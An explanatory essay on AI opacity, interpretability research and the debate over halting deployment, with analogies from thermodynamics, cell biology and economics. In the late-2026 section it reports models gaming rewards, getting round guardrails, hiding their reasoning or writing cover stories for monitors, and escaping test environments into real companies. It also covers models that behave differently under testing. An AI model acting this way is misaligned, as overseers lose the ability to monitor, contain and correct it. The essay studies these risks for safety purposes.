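# Can AI Be Deployed Responsibly Without Full Interpretability?

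## What is an opaque AI system, and how much of one is understood today?

An AI system is opaque when its users or makers do not know all the internal steps that matter to what it does. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are opaque even to the companies that build them. Interpretability research studies a model's internal states and computations to explain or predict its behaviour. So far, it has explained small parts of large models. Some people argue that developers should stop deploying models they cannot fully explain. Others reply that doctors prescribed drugs and engineers ran machines long before anyone knew why they worked, and that the important thing was to know what each drug or machine could and could not do.

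### How developers make a model

A language model generates text through arithmetic. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes how software splits the user's words into chunks called tokens, converts these to numbers and passes the numbers through layers of artificial neurons, the last of which produces one new token. This cycle repeats until the tokens form an answer. What happens in each layer depends on the model's parameters. A large model has billions of these stored numbers, which set how strongly one neuron affects another.

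A training procedure sets those numbers automatically. Developers choose the network's layout, collect data and write the procedure. David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that training strengthens a network's connections when it gets an answer right, weakens them when it gets one wrong, and repeats this billions of times. At the end the network performs well, and its makers know the procedure and every number in the result, but they still do not know what the numbers compute.

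Amodei, who heads Claude's maker, Anthropic, contrasts AI systems with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. No programmer wrote the part of a language model that summarises a financial document, so there is no line of code to check when the summary contains a mistake. Amodei repeats a phrase common in the field, that such systems are grown more than they are built.

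*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can build a capable model with a good training process, without understanding the mechanisms that result. A mechanism is the set of parts and steps inside a system that together produce a given behaviour. The paper cites a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person might add and carry, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only after the network had been trained.

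### Opaque to whom?

A widely used definition of opacity predates today's language models. It comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), a philosophy of science paper that discusses simulations whose calculations are too fast and complex for any group of people to follow. Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those needed to explain or justify the result. The process is essentially opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible to know them all.

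Opacity in this sense depends on the person trying to understand a model as well as on the model itself. A model can be opaque to a customer and somewhat less so to a researcher who has traced one of its behaviours, and it can become less opaque over the years without changing. Humphreys allows that new mathematics might replace a simulation's brute calculation with a solution people can follow, which would remove its opacity. Interpretability rests on a similar hope that, although nobody will ever check a model's multiplications one by one, a shorter account might contain everything relevant. However, Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the knower at all, so greater human ability would not remove it.

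How opaque a system is depends on which elements count as "relevant". In Humphreys's own example, one reader of a proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to count. For decisions about deploying AI, the relevant elements are those that bear on safety, so full interpretability means an account of a model's internals complete enough to show how it produces every behaviour that matters for safety. This standard doesn't require knowing the meaning of every parameter, but it is still severe, since nobody can list the dangerous behaviours of a new model in advance.

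### Access, explanation and mechanism

Discussions of "black boxes" often conflate access to a system's parts, an explanation of its output, and knowledge of its mechanism. Developers of AI models have the access, since they can read every parameter and record every neuron while the model runs, but they have trouble making sense of what they see. Bau contrasts this access with neuroscience, where looking at a handful of neurons can take five years, while a computer scientist can look at billions of neural signals within minutes. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg to illustrate the difficulty of interpretation. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. *Imagine This* (Carter, 2024) applies a scheme by the philosopher Kathleen Creel to deep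 learning. The scheme distinguishes knowledge of one particular run of a program from knowledge of its overall algorithm, because a system can offer one without the other.

Explanations for users serve another purpose. A bank that turns down a mortgage may owe the applicant a reason, and software can supply one, for instance by listing the inputs that most affected the score. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from those that theorists seek through repeated experiment. A list of inputs may satisfy the applicant, but it doesn't explain how the model turned them into a score.

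A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also be false. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 correctly and, when asked how, describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers, who had complete access to the network, found that Claude had instead used two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that determines its last digit. Written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers (also called chain of thought), can be false in the same way. On a hard cosine problem, Claude reported a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it inside the model.

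### Features, circuits and probes

Interpretability research starts from a model's internal activity, or activations, which are the numbers its neurons take on while it processes a particular input. These numbers change with every prompt, while the model's parameters stay fixed between rounds of training.

Researchers first hoped to find one neuron per concept, and they found some in image models, such as neurons that responded to wheels or cars. But most neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the likely reason with a toy code in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Such combinations would let tens of thousands of neurons represent millions of concepts. This idea, called superposition, is still a hypothesis.

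The working unit has therefore become the feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November 2026, define a feature as a structure in a model's internal activity that tracks a concept and has a causal effect on the behaviour connected with it. Researchers mostly look for directions, meaning fixed combinations of neurons, and treat the activity h for an input x as approximately a sum of them:

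h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the direction for one feature, and each α measures how strongly that feature is present. Researchers find the directions by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. Barez and colleagues consider this linear picture a useful approximation in some settings. Some authors also use "feature" for what an internal pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but here it always means the pattern itself.

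A circuit is a set of features or other components, and the connections between them, that together contribute to a behaviour. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the property, but does not show whether the model uses it.

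*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model supplied "Austin", but it might have simply memorised the sentence. To find out, Anthropic's researchers built a replacement model, a stand-in for the original in which 30 million features take the place of neurons. They traced which active features influenced which, and removed the ones that made little difference. In the remaining circuit, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin".

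A trace through the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it by swapping the Texas features for California ones in Claude itself. The output changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that Claude uses the Texas step to reach its answer. Even for this one sentence, the explanation is incomplete. The researchers also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps, the replacement model reproduces Claude imperfectly, and the method does not explain the attention patterns that govern how information moves from word to word.

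### How much researchers understand in late 2026

The method gave satisfying insight, as in the Dallas example, for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then it revealed only a small part of the mechanisms at work. Anthropic estimated that each circuit takes a few hours of work, for prompts of only tens of words. Amodei reported that more than 30 million features had been identified in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, and guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, the catalogue of features is about 3 per cent complete at best.

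Those figures date from 2025, and the tools have since improved. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more reliable version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that shows which concepts are present partway through a model's computation. Barez and colleagues nonetheless conclude that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour and are hard to scale to frontier models, the most capable current ones. Training the replacement components for a model of 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and frontier models have far more parameters. Most circuit methods also explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviour that worries people unfolds over long stretches of text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (July 2026), a review, finds the strongest evidence in narrow tasks and small models such as GPT-2 Small, which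 is far from explaining planning or deception in a frontier system.

Size is only part of the difficulty. Barez and colleagues give the example of neural networks trained on group operations, a family of algebra problems. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023, Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both fell short. If a network built for a single algebra task took three attempts, a complete explanation of a frontier model would be hard to recognise. Astral Codex Ten reports that teams mapping the same language model have also produced different maps. Williams and colleagues would not call that a failure in itself, because biologists also describe one organism at several levels, and there may be no single correct way to divide a system into parts. A map's value for safety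 depends on whether it helps people predict and control the model.

A more hopeful view drew wide attention in October 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in a 26,000-word post that the apparent tangle inside networks may follow a logic that researchers have misread. For example, a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, responds to both cars and cats, and Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that the two share. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals are understood. His estimate can only be a rough judgement, since the field has no agreed way to measure how much of a model it has explained. Still, the sceptics have the better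 case for now, because Cammarata's example comes from an old image model and technical results on modern language models are still to come.

Two of the large laboratories have made their interpretability goals less ambitious, or at least changed them. In December 2025 Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully, but on 3 December 2026 Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers this urgent because models already misbehave in ways that need investigating, and because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without setting out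 the steps in its written reasoning. In April 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. Such a tool could support constraints, which are justified claims that rule out some ways a model could work or behave, and still fall well short of full interpretability.

### Forms of deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, and it can begin long before a public launch. In internal deployment, the developer's staff use the model, for example to write code or run experiments. In limited deployment, selected customers get access, perhaps under contract and for stated purposes. General deployment opens the model to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. The newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #172* that this release gave the public a model of the company's Mythos class with strong safeguards.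 Things can go wrong at every stage. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.

How a model is deployed also affects how opaque it is to its users. Staff at the developer can, in principle, record the model's internal activity and run probes on it. A customer who reaches the same model over the internet usually sees only text, and Barez and colleagues note that such black-box access often prevents any study of the internals. That customer has to rely on tests of the model's outputs and on whatever the developer publishes about the rest.

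## Why do some say the choice is to understand or to halt?

Even a developer with full access to a model can explain only small parts of it, and several prominent people in AI think this is too little to justify deploying very powerful models. Their reasoning has a common core:

1. To deploy a system responsibly, a developer needs good grounds for ruling out grave harm.
2. Behavioural evidence, meaning evidence from a system's inputs and outputs alone, cannot supply those grounds.
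3. Only knowledge of the system's internals can supply them.
4. Nobody has that knowledge for today's large AI models.
5. So nobody should deploy these models until somebody has it.

Few people hold all five steps in exactly this form. The conclusion follows only if the knowledge required in step 3 is the same knowledge missing in step 4, and much of the dispute is about whether it is.

### Who makes the argument, and how far they take it

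Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, hold the strictest position. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building such a system soon, with anything like today's methods and understanding, would be "a death sentence". Their reasoning starts from the fact that developers grow models instead of designing them, so nobody can precisely shape a model's internal workings or predict how the next, stronger model will behave. MIRI's *The Problem* calls for a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence and for an "off switch", meaning the systems governments would need to shut down frontier projects.

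Yudkowsky and Soares judge our understanding of AI by the standard of ordinary engineering. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, they note that IBM's engineers could have explained every number inside Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be, and illustrate this with their favourite success in the field. In late 2024, many models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce examined the parts of a small Llama model that were most active on the word "bigger", and found associations with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauds the demonstration but adds that the same fault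 in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

For Yudkowsky and Soares, better interpretability would be only part of the case for ending a halt. They call insight into a model's thinking enormously helpful but not a full solution, and MIRI considers the prospects grim even with effective interpretability tools. Its reason is that the same planning and persistence would make a superintelligence both useful and dangerous, so researchers would find no separate "bad" circuit to remove.

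In April 2025, Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work, but he did not propose a halt. He was writing about AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He objected to total ignorance, not partial understanding, and wrote in the same essay that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, because each advance makes it easier to find a model's problems. He compared slowing the industry down to stopping a freight train with a toe. He asked instead for more research, for rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and for limits on chip exports to China, which might give interpretability another year or two to catch up.

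By September 2026 Amodei was proposing a slowdown himself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, thought "slowdown" was the wrong way to describe what was needed. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell compares slowing down to approaching a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier that developers can pass only by showing that a system has the necessary safety properties, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must, and he thinks Amodei is really asking for the same thing in his essay. Russell has held this position for years. In a statement to a US Senate forum on AI, he said developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators before release.

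Russell's rule does not mention interpretability, so a developer could satisfy it by proving a model safe in some other way. He doubts that anyone can do so yet. He told CNN (2023) that nobody can tell whether large language models are safe, because nobody knows whether they reason or have learned goals of their own. In *AI Governance Day*, a record of a 2024 meeting by the UN agency ITU, he says the opacity of these models is an obstacle to holding them to the standards of aviation and medicine. His position therefore amounts to a halt until a developer can prove a model safe. Medicine fits his argument a little awkwardly, because clinical trials measure what a drug does to patients and need not explain how it works.

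Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a narrower demand in 2019. She argued that for high-stakes decisions about people, such as bail or medical treatment, institutions should stop using black boxes with explanations added afterwards and use models simple enough to follow. One of her examples was three short rules, based mainly on age and past offences, that predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can use more than a hundred pieces of information. Her argument depends on having a transparent model of similar accuracy, which is often possible when the data is a table of well-chosen facts. Nobody has a transparent substitute for a large language model that writes software. Her argument is therefore a reason for courts not to score defendants with a language model, but not a general reason to withdraw language models from use.

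### The pressure behind the argument in late 2026

Amodei and MIRI set out these positions mostly with future systems in mind. In late 2026, people inside the leading companies are having the same argument about models they have already trained. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

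Mills's sources trace the trouble to two features of current training. First, developers reward models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at gaming the reward, sometimes by getting round safety guardrails. Second, models show less and less of their written reasoning, which monitors have for some time read to catch rule-breaking as it happens. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" that satisfies the monitor. If that is right, developers are losing the easiest partial view they had of how a model reaches its decisions, and are left with its outputs and with internal activity that researchers mostly cannot read.

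The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many employees share the view. But people have said similar things on the record. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who said that the field has no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them. The researcher also said that models from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

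Those models were in internal testing at the time, so halting public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Some people at the companies favour keeping future frontier models in-house, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

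### What good grounds would have to look like

Hardly anyone in the debate disputes that a developer needs good grounds for thinking a powerful system safe. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that in high-risk industries with mature risk management, the developer or manufacturer already carries the burden of proof. The difficulty is how strictly to interpret "ruling out". Aviation regulators ask for evidence that the risk of a crash is low enough, not for certainty that an aeroplane will never crash, and how low depends on the consequences of a failure. If "ruling out" required certainty, even full interpretability would not be enough, because a model that its makers understand completely can still end up in the wrong hands. A more sensible reading would require little evidence for a model that drafts marketing copy and a great deal for one that runs a power grid or trains its own successor.

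### Can behaviour alone supply them?

Studying a model's behavior from the outside can do much to address many kinds of harm. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users to an absurd degree. People noticed the flattery in its answers, worked out the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no one needed to find a circuit inside the model. Potts works on interpretability and thinks it critical, but he writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely, at least in the near term, on large teams of people and AIs attacking it from the outside.

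Flattery is visible in a model's output, but the premise concerns a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and is capable enough to conceal them. Amodei compares testing such a model from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may teach you something, but you wouldn't rely on it. MIRI similarly argues that you cannot learn whether a candidate would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching. There is already evidence that models can behave differently when they are being tested. If a safe model and a concealing one would answer every question in a test the same way, the test cannot distinguish them.

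But testers can do more than ask questions. They can edit a model's written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded nobody is testing it. They can put the same question to many copies that can't coordinate and look for inconsistencies, or give the model a tempting opportunity and see whether it takes it. Each of these methods makes it harder for a model to deceive testers consistently. Potts still expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form, that behaviour alone gives weak grounds for trusting a model that may be both able and inclined to deceive its testers.

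### Are a model's internals the only other source?

A developer can also limit what a model is able to affect by cutting its network access, restricting its permissions or having a person approve each action. Confidence then comes from the model's surroundings, so nobody has to read its internals. MIRI answers that a superintelligence buried deep underground with no connections would be harmless but also useless, and that people build AI so that it can have large effects. This is a good answer for superintelligence but a weaker one for the models most people use today, because plenty of useful work needs very little access. Still, models have escaped from test environments, so developers cannot simply assume their containment works.

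In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, also disputed the premise that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deceptive AI. He once held this view, and still finds the basic idea compelling, since a clever deceiver can say whatever its examiners want to hear, while faking its internal processes seems much harder. But he thinks the argument holds behavioural methods to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. The best tools capture a model's activity only approximately, and superposition makes their findings less clear. Showing that a model has no deceptive mechanism is harder still, because researchers who find none may have missed one. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that either approach will reach it for superintelligence without a breakthrough.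 He recommends combining many imperfect safeguards, including interpretability. He also corrected his post after rereading Amodei's essay, which never explicitly calls interpretability the only reliable path.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are harsher, arguing in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort. That is too strong, since Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude reached an answer about Dallas and then changed the answer. But if Hendrycks and Hiscott are even partly right, anyone who holds that only understanding a model's internals can establish its safety is asking for a very long halt, because researchers may not reach that understanding.

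The best answer to Nanda is that two unreliable methods can fail in different ways. Developers train models on their outputs, so a model may learn to look aligned without being so. If developers never train on interpretability readings, Amodei argues, those readings remain an independent check, much like exam questions the student has not seen. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is concealing bad aims, and that a concealing model would pass every behavioural test as easily as an honest one. After a thousand passes the chance is still 10 per cent. Now suppose the team has a mediocre probe that flags 70 per cent of concealing models and, wrongly, 10 per cent of honest ones. If the probe flags nothing, then

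P(concealing | no flag) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.036

One poor instrument has cut the risk by almost two thirds, while the behavioural tests left it unchanged. Nanda would accept much of this, since he values interpretability as evidence that goes wrong in different cases from other methods. The 70 per cent figure is the weak point, because a team can estimate it only on models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, and a model that became deceptive by itself might look different inside. The independence of the instrument's errors is also fragile. MIRI warns that if developers reject models whose internal activity looks dangerous, training can drive that activity into forms their tools miss. Amodei shares this worry and advises companies to be very hesitant to train on such readings and to consult them sparingly.

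Nanda's reply also offers developers limited reassurance, because if neither method is highly reliable, they still lack the good grounds they need. For superintelligence, he sees a choice between not building it, hoping that earlier AI systems find better methods, and deploying it without fully reliable safeguards, which he describes as rolling the dice. His reply weakens the case for interpretability as the remedy, but not the case for halting the most powerful systems.

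### Some knowledge or full knowledge?

The arguments so far for looking inside a model show that developers of dangerous models need some evidence from the internals, but not that they need full interpretability. Airport staff cannot learn whether a suitcase contains a bomb by asking its owner, so they use a scanner that shows the shapes of dense objects inside. They can let the suitcase through without identifying everything in it.

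The numbered argument treats these two demands as one. If its third step requires only some knowledge of the internals, that step is plausible, but the fourth is false, because researchers have some. If it requires a full account, the fourth step is true, but nothing in the argument establishes that a full account is necessary. A defender has to add that any unexplained part of a model could hide a grave danger that only a full account could rule out. That is at least arguable for a superintelligence, but hard to believe of a small model that sorts invoices and has no access to anything else.

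Partial knowledge of a model has already been of some use. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools, though none had a complete account of the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that whoever decides on a deployment should have "sufficient" understanding, and should show it by explaining, predicting and defending the safety argument under challenge. Their method allows simplifications that are true enough for the decision, and has the decision-maker write down what they do not understand and whether it matters.

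Defenders of halting can accept all this and still have a serious case. Even if partial knowledge could be enough, what developers know now may not be, and Russell thinks they must show that it is. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Nanda, writes that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people get by if they combine it with other techniques. Taken literally, these figures mean that a tool misses about one concept in five on any given occasion. That may be tolerable if the misses are random, but training may have favoured the kinds of thinking that the tools fail to detect, in which case the misses are much less tolerable.

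A reading is also of little use unless people know what a dangerous one looks like, as they do with an airport scanner. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the *Titan* submersible. Its maker, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and relied on them when critics warned that the hull would fail. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, because nobody had a theory of such hulls that could explain what the change meant. The submersible made several more dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

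Engineers can examine a wreck and learn from it, as earlier generations learned from the submarines they lost. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would leave nobody to learn from the failure. This is their best remaining argument, and its force depends on the kind of system. It supports a halt when a system's first serious failure could be irreversible and its makers cannot say which internal readings would count as a warning. Barrett and colleagues applied their own method to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and concluded that an inability to understand highly advanced AI may itself be worth understanding. A decision-maker who has to write down that nobody can interpret the warning signs, and that the harm at stake is extinction, has a good reason to refuse to proceed.

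## What can be known about a system without knowing its mechanism?

People may know a constraint on a system, such as a limit it will never exceed, without being able to describe how the system works. Physicists, biologists and economists have long reasoned with constraints, and their examples show how strong such knowledge can be and where it fails.

### Limits that hold for every design

A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns part of it into work and gives off the rest at a lower temperature. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the two temperatures alone set a ceiling on how well any such engine can do. In modern form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero:

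efficiency ≤ 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat it takes in into work, whatever its design. The proof doesn't depend on how the engine works. If an engine could exceed this limit, someone could use its work to run an ideal engine in reverse, as a refrigerator, and the two together would move heat from the cold side to the hot side without outside power. The second law of thermodynamics forbids that, so no engine can exceed the limit.

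Carnot's limit applies only to efficiency, so an engine within that limit can still burst its boiler. A constraint helps with a safety decision only if it limits the harm people are worried about.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a limit like this special. In *Explanations by Constraint*, Lange (2023) holds that a true constraint restricts the kinds of causes there could have been. If conservation of energy is a constraint, it would still have held in a universe with an extra fundamental force, so we can explain why an isolated system keeps its energy without checking each force. Lange sets aside the looser use of "constraint" to mean any well-established fact that a theory has to fit. *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws* argues that laws don't divide neatly into constraints and coincidences, because the same law can be a constraint in one explanation and a coincidence in another.

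Lange's idea is useful for decisions about AI because it separates claims by which changes they would survive. The second law of thermodynamics would hold however an engine was redesigned. A river bank also constrains the water, but only until somebody digs through it. Most of what developers know about a model is more like the river bank, because it is true of the current model with its current permissions and may stop being true once they retrain the model or connect it to new tools.

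### A ceiling on a cell's growth

A living cell runs a large network of chemical reactions, and biologists find it difficult to measure how fast each enzyme works. They can still say how fast the cell could possibly grow. Imagine a cell that takes in at most 10 units of a nutrient an hour and has two ways to use it. One yields 0.5 units of growth per unit of nutrient, the other 0.3. If the cell sends an amount a down the first route and b down the second, then

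growth = 0.5a + 0.3b ≤ 0.5(a + b) ≤ 0.5 × 10 = 5

Growth cannot exceed 5 units an hour, however the enzymes divide the nutrient between the routes.

Flux balance analysis does the same for real organisms. As Orth, Thiele and Palsson (2010), in *What is flux balance analysis?*, explain, biologists write the known reactions into a table S, with a row for each compound and a column for each reaction. If v is the list of reaction rates, then a cell in a steady state, which uses up each compound as fast as it makes it, satisfies

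S v = 0

Large networks have more reactions than compounds, so many lists of rates satisfy this equation, but a computer can find the highest growth rate that any of them allows. For the bacterium *E. coli*, with glucose intake capped at a realistic level, that rate is 1.65 per hour with plenty of oxygen and 0.47 without it. Both figures agree well with experiments, although the calculation uses no information about the speed of individual enzymes.

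The calculated maximum growth rate is an upper limit, but it predicts the bacterium's actual growth only if the bacterium uses its best route. Orth and colleagues warn that the standard method ignores regulation, the process by which a cell switches enzymes on and off. This can make the prediction wrong, but the limit still holds because switching an enzyme off only removes routes. Missing reactions are a more serious problem, because the limit is reliable only if the list of reactions is complete enough. A cell with a reaction that biologists have not discovered might grow faster than the calculated maximum, and every reconstruction of a whole organism's network has such gaps.

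### Using behaviour to rule out mechanisms

Researchers can also reason from what a system does to how it might work. Green and Jones (2016), in *Constraint-Based Reasoning for Search and Explanation*, describe a study of fruit fly embryos by Eldar and colleagues. A signalling protein forms a gradient across the embryo, and this gradient stays steady even when a genetic change halves the supply of one of the components. Eldar's team ran more than 66,000 simulations of possible protein networks and threw out every one in which halving a component changed the protein's level by more than 10 per cent. This left 198, about 0.3 per cent. The team did not know which of the 198 was right, but all of them produced a sharp gradient through the way the proteins diffused. This suggested that one protein carries another across the embryo, which later experiments confirmed.

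Sometimes the evidence only makes one candidate mechanism more plausible than another. Chen and colleagues compared two theories of the switch that makes a cell destroy itself. They tested simplified versions of each theory with 3,000 random settings and counted how often they reproduced four known features of the switch. The first theory did so 316 times and the second 31 times. That is a good reason to investigate the first theory before the second, but the second could still be true if real cells have one of the 31 settings that worked. Green and Jones call the boundaries that researchers draw this way fallible and provisional.

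In both studies the constraint was a step towards finding a mechanism. Green and Jones argue that a constraint can also explain by itself why systems with quite different parts behave alike. Their main example is how *E. coli* swims. The bacterium changes direction less often when it meets food, then returns to its usual rate even if the food is still there, which keeps it sensitive to further changes. In 2000 John Doyle's research group argued mathematically that any system able to do this reliably must contain integral feedback, in which the system adds up its past errors and corrects for the total. Engineers use the same principle in aircraft. If the group was right, we can infer from the bacterium's behaviour that it contains integral feedback, without examining its parts.

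In 2009 another team found a second network layout that could perform the same function and argued that there were only these two. A later review classed both as forms of integral control, so the original claim still holds at a more abstract level. This history is a reason for caution about any argument that a system "must" have a certain internal feature, because such an argument is only as good as the search for alternatives. Two networks can also satisfy the same principle while differing in ways that matter for some other purpose.

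### What complete access leaves unexplained

AI developers can inspect and alter every part of their system, which cell biologists cannot do with a cell. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much this access helps in understanding a system. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire while the chip started up one of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

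In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others, so a careless reader might conclude that some transistors are specific to one game, such as Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that the games depend on in different ways. In another experiment, the activity of several transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of them were directly involved in setting it.

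The methods found plenty of structure, but they produced nothing like the account an engineering student learns, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit. That account leaves out most of the detail about single transistors. More data would not have produced such an account, because the researchers already had all the data there was.

The disabling experiment showed that the chip cannot start any of the three games if any one of those 1,560 transistors is disabled. A person could rely on that without knowing what the transistors do. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude from "the game needs this part" that "this part is for the game". Jonas and Kording also used fairly basic methods and recorded only the start of each game. They suggest that a chip repeating a single arithmetic operation would have taught them more. AI researchers can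 set up narrow tasks of that kind, so the study doesn't prove that they will fail, but it is a strong reason not to treat access to a system's internals as understanding.

### Bounding a failure rate when records are missing

Economists often draw conclusions from incomplete records. They usually assume enough about the missing cases to get a single answer. Charles Manski of Northwestern University developed an alternative called partial identification, in which the researcher first works out the full range of answers the data allow, then adds assumptions. The idea of calculating such bounds is older, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification (2020)* traces it back nearly a century.

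Suppose a company's system has handled 1,000 cases. The company has records of 900 of them, including 18 failures, and knows nothing about the other 100. If none of those failed, the failure rate is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8 per cent. If all of them failed, it is 118 in 1,000, or 11.8 per cent. In general, as Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, shows,

P(failure) = P(failure | observed) × P(observed) + P(failure | unobserved) × P(unobserved)

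The records supply every term except P(failure | unobserved), which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is therefore always as wide as the unobserved share, here 10 percentage points. Ten times as many cases with the same share missing would leave it just as wide. (Predicting the next 1,000 cases from these would add ordinary sampling error on top.)

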